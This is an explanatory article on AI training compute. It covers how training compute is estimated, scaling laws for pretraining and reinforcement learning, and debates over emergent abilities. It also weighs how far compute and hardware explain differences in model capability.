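# Training compute and AI capability: does hardware alone produce dangerous systems?

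## What is training compute, and what would it mean for hardware alone to make a system dangerous?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. The largest training runs take more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Researchers and regulators use training compute as a rough measure of a model's scale because developers can calculate it before training starts and because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable.

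Training compute depends on chips, electricity and time. People sometimes argue publicly that the chips themselves are the source of danger, for example by claiming that new hardware gave Claude Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, its hacking abilities. Whether such a claim is true depends a good deal on exactly what it means.

### Chips, clusters and training runs

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called parameters. To train the model, software gives it an example, measures how far its output is from the correct one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The software repeats this for billions or trillions of examples. Nearly all of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and an AI chip is a processor built to do many of those multiplications at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known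 AI chips. Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon designs Trainium.

A single chip would take far too long to train a large model, so developers link many chips into a cluster. A training run is the period a cluster spends working on one model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Some well-known runs used fewer chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, lists 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 2,048 H800 chips for the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.

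Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Chip makers quote speed in FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip can do each second. An H100 reaches nearly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the 16-bit number format common in AI training. A cluster also has a speed, whether or not anyone trains a model on it. People use the word "compute" for both the speed and the total, and for the chips as well. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's inputs, estimates that OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million "H100-equivalents" at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. This estimate measures capacity, using peak speed to convert different chips into one unit. Nobody can work out from it how many operations OpenAI used to train a given model.

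### Two ways to estimate training compute

Few developers publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it, usually in one of two ways.

One way is to count the operations that the model's design requires:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. As each token passes through the model, every parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP. The software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more FLOP per parameter. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, so the formula counts only those.

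The shortcut leaves out some operations whose number grows with the length of the text, but these add little to the total. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues calculate 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the shortcut and 4.06 × 10²⁵ with a detailed count.

The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory or from other chips, and because some calculations cannot begin until others have finished. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its database of models, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, while Erben and colleagues give a wider range of 20–60%.

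Epoch works through the case of ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI published in 2020. OpenAI wrote that the large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the V100 being an Nvidia chip of the time. Its peak speed is 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, a day has 86,400 seconds, and Epoch assumes a utilisation of 0.3:

2,500 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 × 86,400 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The calculation gives the same result for 2,500 chips running for one day as for 25 chips running for a hundred days. OpenAI supplied the chip-days, but Epoch assumed the number format and the utilisation, so an error in either would change the estimate. A utilisation of 0.5, for example, would have given 1.35 × 10²². The number format matters because halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's speed.

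Erben and colleagues report that the two methods agree to within a factor of about two when the inputs are good. Epoch favours counting operations because it avoids guessing utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators because a developer can report chips and hours without revealing its model design or dataset size. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act.

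Estimates of training compute have wide margins of error for models whose developers disclose little. Epoch grades its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. Its estimate for GPT-4, which relies on second-hand reports, has the loosest grade, so the top of the range is almost a thousand times the bottom. Epoch sometimes has to infer a model's training compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. It warns researchers to exclude these figures from any study of how compute relates to performance, and rightly, because the figures already assume such a relationship.

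### What a new generation of chips changes

A new chip may do more operations per second, hold more data in memory, exchange data faster with other chips, or do the same work for less money. Peak speed alone can be misleading because memory and links also affect performance. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and links, so Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a utilisation of only 15–35% for pretraining on it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the historical gain in cost-efficiency at about 30% a year.

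The clearest measure of what a chip contributes is MLPerf Training, a set of speed tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Under the rules in MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, entrants in the main division train the same model on the same dataset and are timed on how long it takes to reach a set quality target. According to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, the company's GB300 systems trained up to 1.6 times faster than its GB200 systems at the same scale in the June 2026 round. That is a vendor's best case, and the gain is only in speed, since both systems train the model to the same quality.

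Adding chips also shortens training, but less than proportionally. In MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026), the cloud company CoreWeave reports times of 5.54, 3.09 and 2.02 minutes for the DeepSeek-V3 test on 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 GPUs. The test covers a tiny fraction of a real training run. CoreWeave calls this scaling near-linear, but four times as many chips made the job only about 2.7 times faster, so the largest cluster used about 46% more chip-time than the smallest to reach the same point.

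The developer controls everything else: how the model is designed, how the data is chosen and cleaned, the training method, the safeguards and whether to release the model. Speed still affects what a developer can attempt. Erben and colleagues think it unlikely that training runs will ever last more than a year. Under a time limit like that, using faster chips or more of them increases the maximum training compute. A developer can then use the gain to train a larger model or finish early.

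### Final runs, experiments and use

Besides training the models they release, developers use their chips to test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models that they keep internal. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs behind released models accounted for only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, over slightly different periods, they estimate 22.6% (MiniMax) and 12.3% (Z.ai). These estimates have wide error bars and measure shares of spending. Shares of FLOP could differ, since experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

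Most definitions of training compute exclude experiments. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the work that goes into the final model because, they argue, a discarded experiment adds to general knowledge rather than to any one model's parameters. This is defensible, but it means that a model's training compute understates the compute its developer needed to make it.

Run-time compute is the calculation done when somebody uses the finished model. It used to have little effect on capability. Since late 2024, developers have sold reasoning systems, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer. These systems do better on mathematics, coding and science when they use more run-time compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and serving users.

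### Pretraining, post-training and dangerous capabilities

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, which has usually taken most of the compute, the model picks up broad knowledge by learning to predict huge amounts of text or other data. Post-training shapes what the model does with that knowledge. The developer may train it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answers automatically, so reinforcement learning can run at large scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and run-time compute, and less from making models larger.

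Post-training can matter out of proportion to the compute it uses. Erben and colleagues examine Tülu 405B, which another team built on top of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. One post-training step, which taught the model to prefer better answers over worse ones, took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of what Meta had used to train the original. The average score across a set of tests rose only from 58.2 to 61.2, but the researchers warn that techniques using this little compute can significantly strengthen specific abilities, including ones that bear on serious risks, without noticeably changing the compute total.

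A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or if the system escaped control, such as advanced hacking or helping with biological weapons. These abilities are rarely separate from useful ones. A model that writes working code can also help write malware, and one that summarises scientific papers may help someone plan an attack. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

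A capability also does not cause harm by itself. How dangerous a system is in practice depends on factors that buying chips does not settle: who can use it, which safeguards are in place, what tools it can operate and how well its potential victims have prepared.

### Three different claims

When someone says that hardware makes AI dangerous, they may mean any of three things.

They may mean that compute is *necessary*, so nobody can create a system with a given dangerous capability without a large amount of it. Erben and colleagues take a similar position, writing that less training compute fundamentally constrains what a model can do, at least under present methods. The claim should specify an amount and a date, because better methods keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. It should also specify whose compute counts, because a developer can use relatively little compute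 to train a model on the outputs of one that took far more, a technique called distillation. The larger amount of compute was still necessary, but somebody else supplied it.

People who say that hardware alone makes a system dangerous may mean that compute is *sufficient*. Taken literally, this is false, because a cluster could multiply random numbers for a year, perform as many operations as it takes to train a leading model, and produce nothing. A more defensible version is that good methods and data are so widely available that anyone with enough compute can expect to get the capability. The best support for this version comes from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or training compute. Finding developers who used as much compute as the leaders but did not get the capability would refute it.

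Or they may mean that *a particular chip made the difference*, so that the dangerous ability would not have appeared without, for example, Nvidia's newest product. This does not follow from either of the other claims. Compute could be indispensable even if several kinds of chip could supply it equally well. A developer might also have needed one particular chip to finish a training run in time, even though the chip would have been useless without the developer's data and methods.

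Much of the confusion comes from treating evidence that hardware is necessary as proof of one of the other claims. This mistake is easy to make because every leading model has run on a large number of chips.

### Four tests for a claim about hardware

People outside a developer often don't know which chips it used to train a model. For *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) took a sample in early May 2026 of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They searched each model's description page, its code repository and any linked paper, and found no sign of the training hardware for more than 40% of the models. Nvidia appeared in the results for 1,581 of 3,876 models.

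These numbers are less certain than they look. The most popular downloads are not necessarily the most capable models. The search also counted a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, as strong evidence of Nvidia chips, although a repository may mention CUDA only because users will run the model that way. And the hardware for some of the missing 40% may have been disclosed somewhere the search did not reach. The general picture still holds, and disclosure is no better for closed models. Epoch AI's database lists training hardware for 38% of them, and in some of those cases the information did not come from the developer. Ríos and colleagues point out that public sources connect both Anthropic and OpenAI with Nvidia chips, TPUs and Trainium, but that neither company says which hardware trained which model. Anyone who credits one chip with the abilities of one of their models therefore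 needs further evidence that the chip was involved.

A usable estimate of training compute includes the number of FLOP, the method used to calculate it, the margin of error, and whether the number covers post-training. The type of chip and the size of the developer's cluster are not enough to determine how much compute the training took, since the cluster may have spent most of its time on experiments or on serving users. If the margin of error is a factor of ten either way, the estimates can't support a claim that one model used three times the compute of another.

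Even when a system's training compute is large, showing that it has a dangerous capability requires a test. Erben and colleagues find that training compute predicts average performance over many tasks fairly well but performance on any single task poorly. Dangerous capabilities are mostly a matter of particular tasks. A single reported test score can also mislead badly in either direction. Ríos and colleagues cite work by Epoch AI in which one model, GLM-4.6, scored anywhere from roughly 0% to 85% on the same set of science questions, depending on which company's servers ran it. Hardware is only one of several differences between such services, and a score near zero looks more like the result of a faulty set-up than of a weak chip.

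**Would the capability have appeared on other hardware?** This is the hardest question to answer because nobody trains a leading model again on different hardware to compare, but arithmetic can narrow it down. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, Meta's 16,384 H100s would need about 67 days for the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of Llama 3.1 405B. The V100, the chip used to train ImageGPT, has an eighth of the H100's peak speed, so about 131,000 V100s could do the same number of operations in the same time if they reached the same utilisation. They probably would not, because their memory and links are slower, and the electricity would be expensive. A cluster of roughly that size is realistic, though, since the developer xAI had 100,000 H100s in a single cluster by July 2024. The model could therefore have been trained on older chips, but it would have cost more or come later.

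Chips from other makers are the more realistic alternative. AMD, Nvidia's rival, entered its chips in the language-model tests of the June 2026 MLPerf round, including its first entries on several linked machines. Chips are not perfectly interchangeable, because different designs add up numbers in a different order, and the small rounding differences can build up until a model gives visibly different answers. Ríos and colleagues cite a study that found accuracy varying by up to 9%, in part because of the hardware that ran the model. An effect of that size could push a borderline result over a threshold, but it is far too small to explain why one model can break into a computer network and another cannot.

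## How does more compute make a model more capable?

A developer with more compute can train a larger model, train it on more text, or do both. Either change makes the model better at predicting text, and models that predict text better usually do better at answering questions, writing code and other tasks. Researchers have carefully measured how prediction improves with compute, but a model's performance on any particular task is much less closely tied to how well it predicts text.

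During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large amount of text. The loss would be 0.69 if the model always gave the correct token a probability of 50%, and 2.30 if it always gave it 10%.

Extra parameters lower the loss because a larger model can represent more of the patterns in text. Extra data lowers it because many patterns are too rare to learn from a small sample. Doubling either the parameters or the data doubles the training compute, and doubling both quadruples it.

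### The scaling-law experiments

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured this relationship for transformers, the design behind most current language models. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and their datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss followed a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute cut it by the same proportion, about 11% when the compute was put to its best use. The shape of the model hardly mattered, and one with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

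Kaplan and colleagues also recommended that for every tenfold increase in compute, developers make the model about five times larger and use only about twice as much data. Developers mostly put their compute into size. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that this was a poor use of compute. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model about 3.2 times larger on about 3.2 times as much data.

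They blamed the disagreement partly on how Kaplan and colleagues had scheduled their training. Training software usually makes large adjustments to the parameters at first and smaller ones later. A model measured midway through a long run therefore performs worse than one whose training was planned to end at that point. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and relied on these midway measurements, which distorted their comparison of size with data. Many of their models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

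### What a tenfold increase buys

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from a limited amount of training text. The exponents α and β set how quickly these extra losses shrink as N and D grow.

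The constants in the published paper turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the original paper's graphs, and refitted the formula.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | Besiroglu and colleagues, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
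| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.3658 |

The original team confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early. The team had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which by itself inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The original fit implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected fit gives about 20, which agrees with the other two methods in the original paper. The new constants are still rough; for example, B has a standard error of 1,293.

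To see what the formula implies, take a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which needs about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Then increase the compute tenfold and divide it evenly, for 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants:

before: 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974

after: 1.817 + 0.055 + 0.049 = 1.921

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by less than 3%. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%. But the part of the loss above E, the limit that no model can get below, falls by a third. Another tenfold increase would lower the loss by a further 0.035, so the returns keep shrinking.

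A developer who has plenty of chips but no more text gains less from extra compute. Putting a tenfold increase in compute entirely into parameters lowers the loss by 0.045, compared with 0.053 if the increase is divided evenly between parameters and data. According to the formula, even an infinitely large model trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens could not get below a loss of 1.892, while two evenly divided tenfold increases would reach 1.886.

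These numbers are extrapolations, because the largest models used in the fit had about 16 billion parameters. *Skaling* (2026) reports that the original form of the formula accounts for 99.5% of the variation in loss across one collection of runs, but that its error on the most distant extrapolations is about three times its error within the range of the data. A revised formula roughly halves the error within that range but hardly improves the distant predictions.

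*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget, and that many developers deliberately train smaller models on more data because they are cheaper to run. Meta used nearly 40 tokens per parameter for Llama 3.1 405B.

### Why this is evidence of cause

It is hard to isolate the effect of compute by comparing released models, because companies with more chips may also have better staff and data. The scaling-law experiments largely avoid this problem. The researchers chose each model's size and amount of data themselves and kept most of the rest of the training setup the same, so the differences in loss must come mainly from what they changed. This is strong evidence that using extra compute for more parameters and data causes prediction error to fall.

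More compute lowers a model's loss only by letting developers train a larger model or use more training data, and the formula has no variable for the kind of chip. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models on Google's TPUs, but the formula would predict the same loss if another developer did the same calculations on Nvidia GPUs.

The same paper also contains a good test of whether compute is enough. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with about the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but on more than four times as much text. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla's score already exceeded the 63.4% that a group of forecasters had expected from the best model in June 2023. Model size and the amount of text may not explain the whole difference between the two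 models, because Chinchilla also used a better method of adjusting the parameters and a slightly different mix of text. But total compute was nearly equal, so it cannot explain the difference.

The experiments have other limits. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable models at large scale, and they saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute than they assumed in their formula. Their runs also used less than one pass through the data, so they don't show what happens when a developer runs out of new text and trains on the same text again.

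Kaplan and colleagues calculated in 2020 that their trends had to break down eventually. Beyond around 10²⁴ FLOP, their compute trend predicted a lower loss than their data trend allowed. They warned that this point could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Several developers have since gone past 10²⁵ FLOP, the top of that range, so the 2020 formula is not reliable for current models.

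### From prediction error to skills

A model's usefulness depends on which tasks it can do, and test scores don't improve in step with the loss. On a typical test, a weak model scores at the level of guessing. As the model improves, its score climbs and then levels off near the maximum, forming an S-shaped curve. The same improvement in loss can therefore add twenty points to a score or nothing at all, depending on where on the curve the model is.

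Long answers make the curve steeper. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, all of which must be right, and the model has the same chance of getting each one right. If that chance is 50%, the whole answer is right only 0.1% of the time. At 80%, it is right 11% of the time, and at 95%, it is right 60% of the time. Someone who looked only at whole answers would see a sudden change from failing the task to being able to do it.

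*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists dozens of apparent leaps in ability between smaller and larger models. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On the MMLU benchmark, models trained with about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

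One example is a test called Word in Context, in which a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed it, and OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model's design might be at fault. Chinchilla also failed, but Google's PaLM, which has the same basic design as GPT-3, then succeeded with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. More compute was enough to pass the test without a new design, at least with the data and methods that Google already had.

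### Are the sudden jumps real?

The best-known objection to Wei and colleagues is that the jumps come from how researchers score the models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that all-or-nothing scores create sudden jumps, while scores with partial credit show smooth, predictable progress in the same model outputs. Quanta Magazine reports that in their addition tests, larger models got progressively more digits right, even though scoring only whole answers would have shown a jump.

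*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the argument mathematically. Suppose a model's underlying skill is z = a log s + b, where s is its scale, and a test records a pass only if z exceeds some threshold. As s grows, z rises smoothly, but the recorded score jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six of their tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models that still scored close to chance. They did not think this settled the matter, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, where a model doesn't have to get a long answer completely right.

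Multiple-choice accuracy still scores each question as all or nothing, so Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tried continuous measures on MMLU and a similar Chinese test, C-Eval. These included the probability the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. Both still showed a turning point, with performance improving only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. This seriously weakens the idea that every jump comes from scoring. Some jumps may still be predictable, since a turning point found in one model may help researchers predict the turning point in the next.

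*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) suggests that chance is another source of unpredictability. The researchers trained models to add numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as a model's starting parameters. They tested the models on sums of unfamiliar length. The results fell into distinct clusters instead of spreading around one average, even with a continuous measure of error. Chance could therefore help determine whether a model learned the skill, even among models with the same design and scale. Addition is a narrow task, and chance may matter less for large models with broad training, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that compute determines what a model can do.

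*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that scoring explains some but not all of the reported jumps. It cites sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal workings during single training runs. This conclusion seems right, because Schaeffer and colleagues showed only that a jump on a graph is weak evidence of a jump inside the model, not that such jumps never happen.

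Sometimes the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. A program with nine correct lines out of ten may not run. Partial credit can help researchers anticipate progress, but predicting when a model will complete a whole task still requires knowing where the all-or-nothing score begins to rise steeply.

### Why particular skills are hard to forecast

Researchers often forecast a model's test score in two steps. They predict the loss from the training compute, then predict the score from the loss. The second prediction is less reliable than the first.

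*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or improved suddenly.

Compute can still help on some of these 61% of tasks, because the study counts a sudden improvement as irregular even when the larger models end up better. Some trends may also be missing because the models compared were too similar. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group of models because their losses covered too narrow a range. The trend was clearer in a group with a wider range.

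The text used to measure loss can also change how models compare. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models seemed to improve faster at answering questions in a conversation. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models seemed to improve faster, even though the models and test scores were the same. Small details of a test can matter too. A set of common-sense questions produced an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another that used a different question format and number of answer choices.

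Forecasts are more accurate under controlled conditions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which test accuracy followed a simple power law in training compute when the researchers kept the set-up the same, but it notes that differences between developers' training methods often break such trends. An average over many subjects is also easier to predict than a single skill, partly because it hides the subjects in which a generally better model does worse. Chinchilla, for example, beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

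### Compute in reinforcement learning

All of this concerns pretraining. In reinforcement learning, developers use compute to generate the model's own attempts at problems and to train it on them. They have quickly increased the amount they use. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI used over ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute for its reasoning model o3 as for the earlier o1.

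The team, based mostly at Meta and several universities, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips to find out how such compute affects a model's capability. In most experiments they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. The researchers kept 1,000 problems out of training and regularly measured how often the model solved them.

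The results fitted this S-shaped formula:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of reinforcement-learning compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the curve is. A and B here are unrelated to the A and B in the pretraining formula.

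The formula closely predicted the results of the longest run up to 100,000 GPU-hours, using data from only the first 50,000.

The ceiling limits what hardware alone can do. In one of the fits, B was about 2. With that value, a run at three times C_mid achieves 90% of the possible gain, and a run at ten times C_mid achieves 99%. Beyond that point, more chips would add almost nothing unless the developer also changed something else.

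The choice of method could change the ceiling. In an early version of the set-up, using more precise 32-bit arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The extra precision reduced a slight mismatch between the probabilities calculated by the software that generated attempts and those calculated by the software that learned from them. The uncertainty in the ceiling, estimated from repeated runs, was about 0.02, so the increase was probably not due to chance. The same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the researchers had improved the rest of the method, which suggests that the early set-up was unusually fragile. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings in long ones.

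A stronger starting model helped even more. A larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Letting the model write longer solutions slowed its early progress but raised the highest performance it could reach. So the benefit of reinforcement-learning compute depends heavily on the pretrained model.

Khatri and colleagues tested mostly mathematics, with some programming, and fitted their curves to scores on new problems from the same collection as the training problems. Improving on such problems is easier than improving on unfamiliar work. Some runs that learned from few problems at a time kept improving on these new problems while their scores on other tests stalled. The researchers left long tasks with many separate actions for future work. Their longest run was also small by industry standards. Pretraining Llama 3.1 405B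 would have taken about 26 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, roughly 260 times as many as that run, although on an older chip.

### What the formulas hold fixed

Each formula describes what happens when a developer changes the scale of training and leaves nearly everything else alone.

| Formula | What changes | What stays fixed | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Parameters, data and compute | Transformer design, source of web text, way of splitting text into tokens | Loss on text of the same kind |
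| Hoffmann and colleagues | Parameters and amount of data | Transformer design, data quality and mix, basic training method | Pretraining loss |
| Khatri and colleagues | Reinforcement-learning compute | Starting model, training problems, learning method | Success on new problems from the same collection |

A developer who changes something in the third column needs to fit the constants again, though some conclusions can still hold. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on computer code, they still found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. However, losses are not comparable between datasets, because some kinds of text are easier to predict.

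The amount of compute needed for a skill to appear can also vary. Wei and colleagues warned that better data might let models gain an ability with less training compute, and in their own examples the threshold differs between model families. GPT-3 models began to do three-digit addition and subtraction at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, but Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³, roughly five times as much. The real gap may be smaller, because each family came in only a few sizes and the skill could have appeared anywhere between two of them.

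## How much of the difference between models does compute explain?

The scaling-law experiments can't show how much of the gap between two released models comes from compute, because competing developers also differ in their methods, data and staff. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to estimate compute's share statistically in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They compared training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam questions, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

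Compute explains about 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and about 45% among models from major developers. It also accounts for 77% to 88% of the score of the best model in each period, but that range describes how a single model reached its score, not why models differ from one another.

### The regression

The study fits this equation to the data:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + ε

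On the left, y is a model's score, adjusted so that random guessing counts as zero. Dividing y by 1 − y gives the odds of a correct answer, and the logarithm of those odds is the log-odds. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has about −2.2 and 90% has about +2.2. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows, and converting them to log-odds turns the curve into a straight line. Mertens and colleagues also tried two lopsided versions of the curve and got very similar results.

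On the right, β₀ is a constant and C is training compute in FLOP, calculated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. β is the amount each tenfold increase in compute adds to the log-odds. The period term has one value for each of three spans of time, ending in September 2023, June 2024 and March 2025, and is meant to capture algorithmic progress shared across the field. The developer term captures any lasting advantage a company has over others at the same compute, which the researchers call its "secret sauce". Ten well-known developers each get their own term, and the rest are split into three groups by the average compute of their models. ε is the remainder for each individual model.

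The fitted value of β is 0.79. The compute of the best model rose by a factor of about 5,000 over the study, so take a model that scores 10% and give it 5,000 times more compute:

0.79 × log₁₀(5,000) = 2.92

−2.20 + 2.92 = 0.72, which is a score of 67%

Shared progress between the first and last periods was worth as much as 7.5 times more compute. By itself, it would have done far less for the same model:

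0.79 × log₁₀(7.5) = 0.69

−2.20 + 0.69 = −1.51, which is a score of 18%

So compute had the larger effect mainly because developers increased it so much. The estimate of β is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.19. β could plausibly lie between about 0.41 and 1.17, which would give a score between 34% and 89% in the first calculation.

### Variation across all the models

Large models tend to be recent and to come from particular companies, so the influences in the equation overlap. The researchers divide the credit among them with a method called Shapley decomposition. Suppose that compute alone would explain 40% of the variation in scores, the developer alone 30%, and the two together 50%. Compute adds 40 points if it enters the calculation first but only 20 if it enters second. The Shapley method averages over every possible order, which gives compute 30 points and the developer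 20.

Compute explains 32% of the difference among all 809 models, and the developer explains 14%. Shared progress explains a small share, and 47% remains unexplained. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute's share rises to 45% and the unexplained share falls to 36%.

These shares depend heavily on which models are in the sample. Models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. If every model had used nearly the same amount, compute would explain almost none of the variation, even if its effect on each model were unchanged.

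The sample also contains many modified versions of the same models. Most of the data come from a public leaderboard, where 770 entries derive from 211 base models. The researchers usually assigned a modified version the same number of training tokens as its base. Two versions of one base model therefore usually have the same recorded compute, and the equation attributes any difference in their scores to other factors. The 32% is a fair description of this collection of models, but it isn't a general measure of how much compute matters.

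### The best model in each period

The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with an adjusted score of 30.2%, and the best in the last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 84.6%. For each model, the researchers divided the equation's compute term by the sum of all its terms. Compute's share was 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5.

The study's abstract rounds this to 80–90% of "performance differences" at the frontier. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a short notice about the study, describes it as 80 to 90 percent of performance. The notice's wording is closer to correct, because each percentage describes the level one model reached, not its lead over another.

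A share of a level needs a starting point, and logarithms of compute have no natural one. Working backwards from the published coefficients, both percentages come out right if compute counts from about 10¹⁸ FLOP, where the equation predicts a score of roughly 0.1%. Other starting points give quite different answers with the same data and the same equation:

| Compute counts from | Compute's share, Llama 2 70B | Compute's share, GPT-4.5 |
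|---|---|---|
| 1 FLOP | 93% | 95% |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 77% | 88% |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 62% | 84% |
| 10²³ FLOP | 34% | 78% |

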